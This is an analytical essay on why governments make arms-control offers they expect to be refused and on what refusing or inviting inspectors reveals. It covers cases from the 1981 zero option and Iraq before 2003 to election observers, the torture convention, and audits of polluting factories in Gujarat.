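American papers from the time show a strong interest in how the offer would be received abroad. Allen's *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1981) contains the papers that Reagan's national security adviser circulated in October 1981 for a White House meeting. One memorandum suggests that a zero proposal could "capture the imagination of NATO and indeed, the world". It also notes that the United States would not have been entering the talks if it had not already promised to. The CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981), a briefing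 of 10 November, lists how to handle a zero proposal as one of two key issues that Reagan still had to decide. He announced the offer eight days later.

According to History News Network, Reagan gave the speech at an hour that suited European audiences. One official later recalled that the zero option had met a primary objective of the administration, calmed some of the antinuclear feeling and answered Soviet propaganda well. Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, explained that the government needed a plausible case for deploying the missiles, and the most plausible was that it was willing to do away with them. So the propaganda worked only if Europeans believed the offer, and it is harder for a government to back out once it has persuaded people that it is willing.

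Officials also disagreed about what the offer was for. Its most effective champion was Richard Perle, whom Time described as the administration's most tenacious hard-liner, although the idea had come from Europe. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, places Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation, between the hard-liners and the supporters of a nuclear freeze. In the summer of 1982, Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk outside Geneva. The United States would give up its planned Pershing II missiles but keep some of its cruise missiles. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* reports that Perle urged the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to fight the deal, and that Weinberger persuaded Reagan to reject it. The Kremlin rejected it too, probably hoping to keep all the American missiles out. Afterwards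 the zero option became "a millstone" for the administration, because a proposal for zero missiles was hard to compromise on.

Five years later the two countries signed a treaty that went further than the original offer by also eliminating shorter-range missiles. It gave them 18 months to eliminate those and three years to eliminate the intermediate-range ones. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive. Many Soviet officers objected to including the shorter-range missiles, but the military supported the treaty because the American missiles could reach Soviet targets so quickly.

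Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* concludes that the experts who had dismissed the offer as propaganda were wrong. The treaty shows that they were wrong to think Moscow would never accept, but it is weaker evidence of what Reagan's officials wanted in 1981, because the bargain had since changed. The first offer asked Moscow to give up existing missiles in exchange for planned ones. After the United States began deploying its missiles in late 1983, Moscow could get existing missiles removed in return. The Soviet Union also had a new leader. Perle could have favoured the zero option because he expected Moscow to refuse, while Reagan meant it and Nitze preferred something more modest.

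An offer that stays open gives the other side many chances to accept. If the chance of acceptance is, for illustration, 5% each year, the chance that the other side accepts within six years is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A sender that thinks only about the first reply may therefore underestimate the risk that its offer will be accepted. A change of government on the other side could also raise the annual chance sharply.

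By 1987 the zero option had been American policy for so long that the United States would have had trouble disowning it. The Soviet Union had become the public advocate of Reagan's idea, and *Milestones*, a State Department history, describes NATO's foreign ministers that summer as removing the last major obstacle to accepting "the Soviet proposal".

In June 1986 a US Navy captain attending a State Department seminar wrote in *Nuclear Arms Control* (Davis, 1986) that each side in the Geneva talks publicly made proposals it knew the other could not accept, then accused the other of intransigence for refusing them. He thought continued talks without agreement suited Western governments, which could calm their voters without having to decide whether to trust Moscow. He still wanted an agreement but doubted that either leader had the political will for one. The two leaders signed the treaty eighteen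 months later. His description may have been accurate when he wrote it, which is a reason not to assume that an offer made to be refused will always be insincere.

### Inspection "anywhere, anytime"

The missile talks also tested an American demand for inspection. In March 1987, Washington proposed inspections at any time and place, which Soviet governments had refused for decades. The United States would have had to grant Soviet inspectors the same access.

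A member of the American team wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that substantial parts of the Reagan administration did not want any agreement that could be reached. They argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because the idea was unrealistic. It would have meant, for example, letting Soviet inspectors rummage through the White House basement or commercial laboratories. The team's hardest negotiations were often with officials in Washington rather than with the Soviets.

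Then Moscow accepted, and in August the United States trimmed its verification plan. *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported the official explanation. The earlier proposal would have let each side keep 100 warheads on these missiles, so inspectors would have had to count the missiles leaving the factories. Under a complete ban, any missile inspectors found would be a violation. A State Department spokeswoman denied that the United States had backed off and promised the most stringent verification in the history of arms control. Time nonetheless wrote of Reagan's "retreat on verification", and Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov praised the softer American position.

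The official explanation has some merit. A total ban is easier to verify than a permitted number of missiles, and Moscow had only recently agreed to a worldwide ban. But the ban did not make it easier to find missiles hidden at undeclared sites, and finding those was the best argument for inspections anywhere at any time. The wish to keep Soviet inspectors out of American buildings better explains the retreat from inspecting undeclared sites. We can't use the timing to separate the two motives, because Moscow accepted intrusive inspection and the complete ban within a few months of each other.

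The treaty's inspection rules were narrower than the slogan but stricter than anything the two countries had accepted before. An American inspection official later told a meeting of the National Academies that the treaty was in no sense an "anyplace, anytime" regime. He could inspect only the 133 "inspectable activities" on an agreed list, and only for the types of missile the treaty covered. Within those limits, his teams took detailed measurements that required unprecedented access. Each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and fewer for the next ten. The Los Angeles Times reported that the first Soviet team to use this right, ten people, arrived at an American air base near Frankfurt. The United States set up a new agency to conduct and receive inspections. More than 230 took place in the first year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range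 Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Any American officials who had pushed for inspections to prevent a treaty ended up helping to create this system.

The same demand appeared in the negotiations on chemical weapons. In 1983 Halperin had already listed the American insistence on inspection there as a joker, alongside the zero option. In 1987 Moscow agreed to inspections that a country could not refuse, and Washington later retreated from its own demand. The convention signed in 1993 lets an inspected country limit what inspectors see to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. That limit is sensible, since chemical plants have trade secrets and military bases hold other equipment. But those secrets already existed when the United States first demanded unlimited access, and its officials apparently gave them less weight while they expected the Soviets to refuse.

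An offer that is expected to be refused can hide the sender's own objections, because the sender doesn't have to reveal what it would refuse to show until an inspector is likely to arrive. Acceptance brings out those objections and helps the receiver tell whether the sender wants to withdraw or to protect something specific. In the missile talks, the United States gave up the slogan but kept negotiating a list of sites and a schedule of visits. In 1955, it had put all its earlier proposals in doubt and offered no list of its own.

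### Who decides after the other side accepts

The models in earlier sections treat a government as a single sender with one type, which fits the American records badly. In December 1954 a working group from the State and Defense departments recorded the departments' disagreements over arms control, according to the titles in Evangelista's notes. Collins reports that John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, saw disarmament talks as a chance for propaganda, and that he kept making Stassen check small points with Washington during the test-ban talks of 1957. Stassen later accused Dulles of deliberately wrecking those talks. Nitze and Perle were similarly divided in 1982.

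Officials can support the same offer for opposite reasons, some because they hope it will be accepted and others because they are confident it will be refused. Those counting on refusal may even insist on the most generous terms. The question of whether "the Americans" were sincere in 1981 may therefore have no good answer. A better question is which officials would be in charge if Moscow accepted. In 1955 the sceptics prevailed after the Soviet proposals. In 1987 Reagan wanted a treaty, and the officials who had hoped to prevent one could only argue about its terms.

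An observer without access to the archives can still look for signs of this. Halperin argues that the United States made progress in arms control only when a powerful official, with the president's backing, was committed to an agreement and able to overrule the bureaucracy. His examples are Averell Harriman, who negotiated the partial test ban in Moscow within weeks, and Robert McNamara, who wanted to stop an expensive missile defence system. An offer is unlikely to survive acceptance if the only people defending it are press officers or officials who have opposed every similar agreement.

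The Soviet acceptance also deserves some suspicion, because it may itself have been made to be refused. If Moscow expected Washington to abandon "anywhere, anytime" inspection, it could accept the demand at little risk and get credit for openness. The inspections that followed are better evidence of Soviet willingness than the announcement was. No comparable inspections followed the Soviet proposals of May 1955, so historians still cannot tell how many inspectors the Soviet Union would have admitted.

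### Whether these cases are too striking

These cases cannot show what share of disarmament proposals were insincere, because historians may remember them only for their surprising outcomes. If governments made 200 proposals during the Cold War and backed away from four after an acceptance, books would discuss those four at length. The others might include many sincere offers that led to dull agreements, and many insincere ones that nobody tested by accepting.

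Nogee's claim that every plan contained a joker is especially vulnerable to this objection. He illustrates it with three subjects and says he could not review all the proposals in a short study. He also identifies jokers after the other side has refused, when almost any disputed clause can look like one. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to list all the proposals from a period, mark the clauses they expected to cause refusal before reading the replies, and compare their predictions with the results. The private records would then show how often the drafters had expected the same clauses to cause refusal.

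A single case is enough to show that an offer can outlast the motives of the people who made it, and the zero option is a fairly good one. The evidence that governments retreat from their offers after acceptance is stronger because it spans different presidents, subjects and decades, but most of it concerns the United States. Soviet archives might contain just as many examples. Nogee thought jokers were more common on the Soviet side, since Moscow opposed most forms of controlled disarmament more strongly.

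Two less famous negotiations in 1958 also produced different results. That summer, scientists from eight countries in the two blocs met to decide whether a control system could detect nuclear tests. They had no power to agree to a ban, and Nogee calls their conference an unqualified success. Later that year, East and West held the conference on preventing surprise attack that Halperin remembers as the first serious American attempt at an agreement. The two sides met thirty times but agreed on nothing, not even on what a surprise attack was, although at least one of them had sincerely wanted a result.

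## What a refusal to be inspected shows

People often treat a refusal to let inspectors in as an admission of guilt. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate papers that gave this suspicion a formal basis. In their models, as Kartik summarises them, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose a company's safety is at level 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and an inspection would reveal which. Outsiders trust the company according to the level they expect. If every company refused inspection, outsiders would expect the average, 2.5, so companies at level 4 would gain by letting inspectors in. The remaining refusers would then average 2, so companies at level 3 would gain by doing the same. That would lower the average to 1.5, and companies at level 2 would follow. Only companies at level 1 have nothing to gain from inspection, so outsiders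 can conclude that any company still refusing is at level 1. Economists call this unravelling.

### How an innocent party comes to refuse

Unravelling requires that disclosure is free, that outsiders can check it, and that they know the sender is able to disclose.

Suppose an inspection costs a company 1.2, perhaps because work stops for a month. A company at level 4 still gains by opening up, since 4 − 1.2 is 2.8, which is more than the 2.5 it would get by refusing. But a company at level 3 would end up with 1.8, less than the 2 it gets by refusing. The process stops after one step, so some of the companies that refuse are fairly safe.

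If outsiders can't check what a company shows them, every company can claim to be at level 4, and disclosure becomes cheap talk. The problem is usually less extreme in arms control, where inspectors can easily confirm a weapon that a government shows them but find it much harder to confirm that the government has none. A government that destroyed its weapons without keeping records could open every building and still not prove that the weapons are gone, so it gains less from allowing inspections.

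Outsiders may also not know whether a company is free to allow inspection. Suppose half of the companies at every level have contracts that forbid it, and outsiders can't tell which ones. The companies that are free to choose will allow inspection at levels 3 and 4 and refuse it at levels 1 and 2. The average level of all the companies that refuse, including those bound by contract, is then about 2.17, and a third of them are at level 3 or 4.

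The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on what good news is. A government that proves it has no weapons reassures a rival that fears an attack but may encourage a rival that is considering one.

### When a weak state wants its rival to wonder

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that can refuse inspectors to keep a big power unsure whether it has advanced weapons. The big power may be a dove, which never attacks; a hawk, which attacks whether or not the small power has advanced weapons; or an opportunist, which would attack an unarmed state but would normally leave an armed one alone. The small power is probably "normal" but has a small chance of being "crazy", the paper's term for a government that might share its weapons with terrorists.

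The small power decides whether to start a weapons programme, learns whether it has worked, and then admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

In an invented example, the big power has a 20% chance of being a hawk, 50% of being an opportunist and 30% of being a dove. The small power loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 5 if it is attacked while armed. It also loses 1.5 if it runs a weapons programme, which works half the time.

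If inspectors always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power faces a 70% chance of attack and loses 7 on average, while an armed one faces a 20% chance and loses 1 on average. Weapons therefore reduce its average loss by 6. A weapons programme that succeeds half the time is worth 3, twice what it costs, so every small power starts one.

If the small power always refuses inspectors, some opportunists hold back in case it is armed. Since nobody can see its weapons, having them doesn't make an attack less likely, only less damaging. If the chance of attack is 60%, a weapons programme is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.5, which is what it costs. A normal small power then starts a programme only some of the time, but often enough that uncertainty about its weapons deters some opportunists and partly replaces the weapons themselves.

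An unarmed state that broke this pattern by admitting inspectors would raise its chance of being attacked from 60% to 70%. An armed state might hope to deter opportunists by admitting them, but the big power could conclude that only a crazy government would show off its weapons, and attack for that reason. Both therefore refuse, and the big power can't tell from a refusal whether a state is armed. The model also has an equilibrium in which the small power admits inspectors only when it is armed, so a refusal means it is unarmed.

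Ambiguity can hurt the small power. In the example, the small power loses 6 on average under ambiguity, compared with 5.5 if inspectors always reveal the truth, partly because some opportunists attack an armed state they would otherwise have left alone.

The big power can try to get more information by talking first. An inspection's findings would not change what hawks and doves do. They only want the small power to stay unarmed, so they send a conciliatory message, and the small power stays closed to inspectors and sometimes decides not to build weapons. Opportunists who want to know more send a tough message demanding inspection. The small power then expects inspectors to expose any weakness, so it always starts a weapons programme. The demand therefore produces information but also leads to more arming. This equilibrium breaks down if the big power is much more likely to be a hawk than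 a dove, because a conciliatory message then no longer reassures the small power.

The finding that ambiguity can reduce arming depends on why the strong state would attack. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, assume that the strong state wants to attack only if there is a bomb to destroy. In their model, some weak states would rather suffer a strike than lose face by opening their sites. The strong state may attack such a state even after its own intelligence correctly reports that there is no bomb. Less reliable intelligence never makes the weak state in the model less likely to build a bomb, and sometimes makes it more likely.

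### Iraq before the 2003 invasion

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. According to the Arms Control Association, Resolution 687 put the burden of proof on Iraq and made the lifting of sanctions depend on its compliance. Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002.

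In February 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, reported that this time his teams almost always got prompt access. They had entered a presidential palace without notice. They found some empty chemical warheads, as well as missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began destroying under supervision. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. But Iraq could not fully document what had happened to its old weapons, and many of its scientists were unwilling to be interviewed alone.

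The United States invaded in March. Its search team, the Iraq Survey Group, later concluded that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but that it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Saddam seems to have wanted some doubt to remain. According to a study of the regime's inner workings cited by Baliga and Sjöström, he told his closest colleagues that Iraq had no such weapons but "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had worried about Iran. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, uses the FBI interviews to argue that he was bluffing to deter Iran and other enemies. But a defeated leader has an obvious reason to describe a disaster as a strategy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, endorse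 research that found no evidence for the Iran explanation and ample evidence against it.

They argue instead that Saddam feared for his own safety. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The security office that hid Iraq's weapons work also guarded Saddam. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

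Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed in the 1990s involved sites connected with that office or with Saddam's palaces. A fear of assassination explains this pattern better than a general wish to seem armed. But outsiders could not have used the pattern to rule out hidden weapons, because a regime that had them would also have kept inspectors away from the office that hid them.

The gaps in Iraq's records suggest another motive. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraqi leaders expected new admissions to make sanctions less likely to be lifted, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates. This account fits 2002 and 2003 better than fear of assassination does, because by then Iraq was admitting inspectors to sensitive buildings but still failing to account for its past weapons programs.

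All three motives could have led an unarmed Iraq to hold something back. Suppose an observer in 2002 was 60% confident that Iraq had banned weapons, and expected 95% of armed governments in its position to cooperate incompletely, compared with 70% of unarmed ones. Iraq's incomplete cooperation should have raised the observer's confidence only to about 67%. According to Coe and Vaynman, senior American officials took Iraq's refusal to allow fully transparent inspections as evidence that it was hiding weapons work, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might also be protecting itself.

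Coe and Vaynman believe that, without this danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. Whether they are right depends on what Washington wanted. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes a "security school", which stresses fear of weapons and terrorism, and a "hegemony school", which stresses the wish to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, the United States was closer to Baliga and Sjöström's hawk, and Saddam might have gained very little by opening every palace to inspectors.

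### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman generalize Saddam's problem in a model of arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information in a war or an arms race than keep the agreement.

Suppose a government will cheat on an arms agreement unless inspectors have at least a 70% chance of catching it. Visiting only declared factories gives inspectors a 50% chance. Visiting military bases as well raises this to 80%, but also shows the rival where the air defences are, and the rival would then prefer to strike. So the two governments cannot reach a workable agreement, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

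In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a government was complying, the two sides could always find a workable level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat. Monitoring is harder to agree on when inspectors might also see other secrets. Uranium enrichment plants are large and few, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. But work on turning uranium into a bomb could take place at many military bases, and checking them all would expose a great deal.

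Between the world wars, Britain refused inspection to hide its weakness, though an outsider might have suspected a secret arsenal. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The government feared that if France learned of this, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The same great powers did agree to limit large warships, which take years to build and could be counted by spies without inspectors. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces, where only inspectors could have verified the limits. This contrast is some of the best evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument, because the governments were the same in both cases but the need for inspectors differed.

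During the Cold War, both superpowers worried about what inspectors would see. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". During the missile talks of the 1980s, American officials devised a sensor for a factory exit that would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their own military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and the Politburo could accept inspectors once it stopped treating embarrassment as a military danger.

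Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Much is therefore at stake when inspections fail, but this figure doesn't establish how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented, since governments also had other reasons to arm.

### Why people believed South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them under President F. W. de Klerk. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 but did not publicly disclose the bombs until de Klerk told parliament in March 1993. Like Iraq, it had disarmed in secret and destroyed many of its papers. Yet the International Atomic Energy Agency found no evidence that South Africa's account was incomplete, and most governments accepted that the bombs were gone.

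De Klerk's admission helped because it was damaging. A government that still had bombs would have had little reason to admit ever building any. South Africa then let inspectors visit former weapons sites and question people who had worked on the programme.

South Africa's bombs used highly enriched uranium, and the operating records of the plant that made it had survived. Inspectors could therefore also estimate how much the plant had produced and compare this with the amount South Africa had declared. Some uranium is always lost in processing, so the figures could not match exactly, but a large hidden stock would have been hard to reconcile with them. Iraq had secretly destroyed many chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and could not show inspectors a comparable record.

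South Africa also had less to fear from inspectors. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops had left Angola, and no foreign government was using the inspections to plan de Klerk's overthrow. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, South Africa could prove its compliance without much danger to itself. Its openness is therefore a poor standard for judging a government whose enemies are trying to remove it.

Even South Africa kept quiet about its former nuclear arsenal for almost two years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An observer who asked about the bombs in 1992 and got no answer would have been right to suspect a secret but wrong to conclude that the bombs still existed.

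### How to tell a real secret from a pretext

A party may refuse inspection to protect a legitimate secret or to hide a violation. The best test is to offer a check that would protect the secret and still catch the violation, like the sensor at the missile factory. An honest party has good reason to propose such a check, or at least to accept one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer is 40% confident that a refusing government is honest, and thinks 60% of honest governments but only 15% of cheating ones would propose a check of this kind. A proposal should raise the observer's confidence to about 73%, and the absence of one should lower it to about 24%. This applies only if the proposed check would work. According to the online appendix by Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union argued in the early talks on a nuclear test ban that mandatory inspections would amount to espionage and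 that inspections should be voluntary. Voluntary inspections would have protected Soviet secrets, but they would also have let a violator turn away the only team that could catch it.

It also helps to check whether the refuser accepts inspection where it has nothing sensitive to protect. In 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspections in Antarctica, where inspectors could not threaten its other military capabilities. This suggests that it did not object to inspection as such, though it doesn't show what it was hiding at home.

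If the refuser proposes no alternative, the receiver can design a less revealing check and offer it. In the late 1990s Iraq objected, with some grounds, to American inspectors and to surveillance flights by American U-2 aircraft. MERIP's *Legalism and Realism in the Gulf* (1998) reports the complaint that inspectors were giving intelligence to governments that planned to attack the sites the inspectors wanted to enter. An analysis published by the Washington Institute judged that the inspections could, strictly speaking, have continued without Americans but not without the flights, and warned that letting Saddam choose his inspectors would set a dangerous precedent.

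The UN could have offered Iraq equally qualified inspectors from other countries while keeping the flights and controlling who saw the photographs. If Iraq had refused that offer, espionage would have been a less convincing excuse. Iraq did agree to special procedures for some sensitive sites, including diplomatic escorts at the palaces in 1998. These agreements were modest evidence that its security fears were real, but critics saw them as obstruction. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* argued that the restrictions Iraq negotiated had weakened inspection. *Saddam's Trap* (Ritter 1998), a former inspector's account, reports that inspectors believed the sensitive sites held documents about banned weapons.

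A neutral inspector can sometimes protect a party's secrets by reporting only whether that party is complying, and some designers of checks on AI agreements hope to do the same. But both sides must trust the inspector, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that the UN teams would keep its secrets. Narrow wording helps, as it does with exit clauses, so a company that wants to redact trade secrets from an AI evaluation should specify the kinds of information it would redact.

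The party demanding an inspection should also ask whether it would accept the same one. In 1984, during talks on chemical weapons, the Defense Department wanted to demand unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States could not accept such access itself. A Soviet refusal would have revealed little about Soviet chemical weapons, since much of the American government would have refused too.

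Sometimes no check can both protect a secret and catch a violation. In Iraq, for example, inspectors could not have questioned the officials who hid the weapons without questioning the people who guarded Saddam. When even an honest party would have no safer check to propose, observers can learn little from the failure to propose one. Evidence from outside the inspections, such as defectors' accounts or equipment purchases, then matters more.

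## Inviting inspectors without intending to be checked

When outsiders treat a refusal as an admission of guilt, even a government with something to hide may let inspectors in. Once such governments start inviting them, an invitation becomes weaker evidence of sincerity. The clearest examples come from elections, where many governments have invited foreign observers and then cheated while the observers were there.

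### How election observers became hard to refuse

Foreign observers were almost unknown at elections in sovereign countries in 1960, but by 2006 most national elections had them. The political scientist Susan Hyde argues in *Catch Us If You Can* (2011) that governments that really were becoming democratic started inviting observers to prove it to foreigners who rewarded democracy. As more of them did so, people came to believe that every true democrat invited observers, and they took a government's failure to invite them as a sign that it was undemocratic. Even "pseudo-democrats", Hyde's term for undemocratic leaders who present themselves as democratic, then had a reason to invite observers and risk a bad report.

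The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this. As in earlier examples, the observer starts 40% confident that a government is sincere. The figures in the last column hold if a cheating government cares only about this confidence and a bad report reduces it to zero.

| Stage | Sincere governments that invite | Insincere governments that invite | Confidence after an invitation | Confidence after a refusal | Chance of escaping a bad report at which a cheat should invite |
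|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 1% | 87% | 38% | Above 43% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 86% | 7% | Above 8% |
| Late | 99% | 80% | 45% | 3% | Above 7% |

Early on, a government that doesn't invite inspectors sees confidence in it fall only from 40% to 38%. In the middle stage, refusing is so damaging that a cheating government should invite inspectors even if it will probably get caught. By the late stage, so many cheating governments have done this that an invitation barely raises confidence, but refusing still lowers it sharply, so honest and cheating governments alike have to keep inviting inspectors.

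A government that cheats can also improve its chance of avoiding a bad report. Observers look at media time, violence against the opposition, voter education and the distribution of materials, according to The Daily Universe's *Unintentional implications of international election monitoring are concerning* (2012), a report of a lecture by Hyde. A government that knows what observers check can cheat in other ways. Hyde's book *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* describes an escalating contest in which governments look for manipulation that monitors will miss and monitors adapt. Governments can also choose friendlier observers. In 2002 Zimbabwe expelled the head of the European Union's mission but admitted a South African mission, which called the result legitimate.

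Even so, observers can reduce a cheating candidate's vote. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, foreign observers were assigned to polling stations almost at random, so Hyde could compare the stations they visited with the rest. The incumbent's share of the vote was about six percentage points lower at visited stations in the first round and about two points lower in the second, though he still won. In Indonesia in 2004, she assigned observers at random, and their visits measurably changed the incumbent's vote. That result is harder to interpret because most people regarded the election as democratic.

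The Armenian result suggests that observers made cheating harder where they were present, but they could not be everywhere. Inviting observers who publish their findings therefore still hurts a cheat, though less than refusing them does.

### Why governments that torture ratified a treaty against it

The UN Convention against Torture, which came into force in 1987, requires governments to outlaw torture and to report on their efforts to prevent it. A committee of experts reviews the reports. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, found that dictatorships that used torture were more likely to ratify the convention between 1985 and 1996 than those that did not. On one of his two measures, no dictatorship free of torture ratified it, while those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4% a year and those with frequent torture at 5.8%.

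Of the 129 authoritarian regimes in a later dataset, 74 never signed the treaty. If dictators signed simply because they had no independent courts to enforce it, and signing therefore had no consequences for them, nearly all of them should have signed.

Vreeland argues that multiparty dictatorships torture more and are also more likely to sign the convention against torture. Where one party or one man holds all the power, people are too frightened to resist, so the regime has little need to torture and no interest in gestures against torture. Where a dictator tolerates other parties, some of their members go further than he allows, and he has them tortured. Those parties also have enough influence to win small concessions, such as signing the convention. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile legalised several parties in 1987, signed the convention that year and ratified it the next.

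Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, argue that dictators sign because they intend to break the treaty and want their opponents to know it. The convention lets other countries prosecute or extradite torturers, which matters mostly to leaders who have lost power. Suppose signing adds a penalty of 10 for a leader who falls. A ruthless regime with a 5% chance of falling expects to lose 0.5, and a weaker one with a 40% chance expects to lose 4. If signing discourages the opposition enough to be worth 2, only the ruthless regime signs. Signing then meets the condition for a separating signal, but it identifies the regimes most determined to stay in power. The opposition learns from it that resistance is hopeless.

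Hollyer and Rosendorff find that dictatorships that went on to sign scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on measures of torture than those that never did. Signatories also lasted longer in office, and there are signs that opposition activity fell after they signed. Hollyer and Rosendorff object that Vreeland doesn't explain how the treaty would restrain a dictator or, if it wouldn't, why opposition parties would push for it. When Vreeland controls for the presence of opposition parties and many other factors, the link between torture and signing is no longer statistically significant. Hollyer and Rosendorff reply that the link's estimated size hardly shrinks, and that torture and opposition parties are too closely correlated for the data to separate their effects.

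The longer survival of signatories fits their theory, but it would also follow if secure dictators signed because they never expected to face a foreign court, regardless of how their opponents interpreted the signature. Dictators who make concessions to other parties might also last longer. Records of how opposition leaders understood a signature at the time would be better evidence. The idea that dictators signed to win favours from abroad has less support. *The Bad Ass Theory* (2010), a Monkey Cage blog post on the dispute, cites Beth Simmons and others, who object that authoritarian states don't seem to have received any.

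On either account, a dictator's signature is poor evidence that he will stop torturing. Whether he accepts the convention's optional articles is better evidence. The committee can consider complaints from other governments only if the accused country has accepted Article 21, and complaints from individuals only if it has accepted Article 22. Vreeland reports that many more dictatorships joined the convention than accepted either article.

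### A chemical industry code without outside checks

American chemical companies faced a similar demand for reassurance after a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas and killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to verify it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

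They compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that federal law required factories to report. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and checked whether each factory emitted more or less than others of its size in the same industry.

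Members were larger, better known and dirtier than comparable companies. After 1990, they improved more slowly relative to their industry. In absolute terms, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points compared with the late 1980s, while members' rose by about 2.

These figures suggest that the programme did not make members clean up faster than other companies, but they don't prove that joining made companies worse. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, members' slower relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or improved in areas that emissions data don't cover.

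Dirtier companies' reasons for joining are also unclear. King and Lenox suggest that a code can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes good and bad companies look alike and gives a bad one something to point to after an accident. But a dirty company also has more to learn from its competitors, which is another reason to join. If bad companies were increasingly joining for cover, the membership should have become dirtier over time, but it did not.

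### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Responsible Care had no outside inspectors. The Indian state of Gujarat did, but the factories chose and paid them. Since 1996, its more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

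Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half the plants in a treatment group and changed four things there:

- **Choice:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
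- **Payment:** A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

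The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of those plants without warning their auditors.

| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |

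Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The back-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

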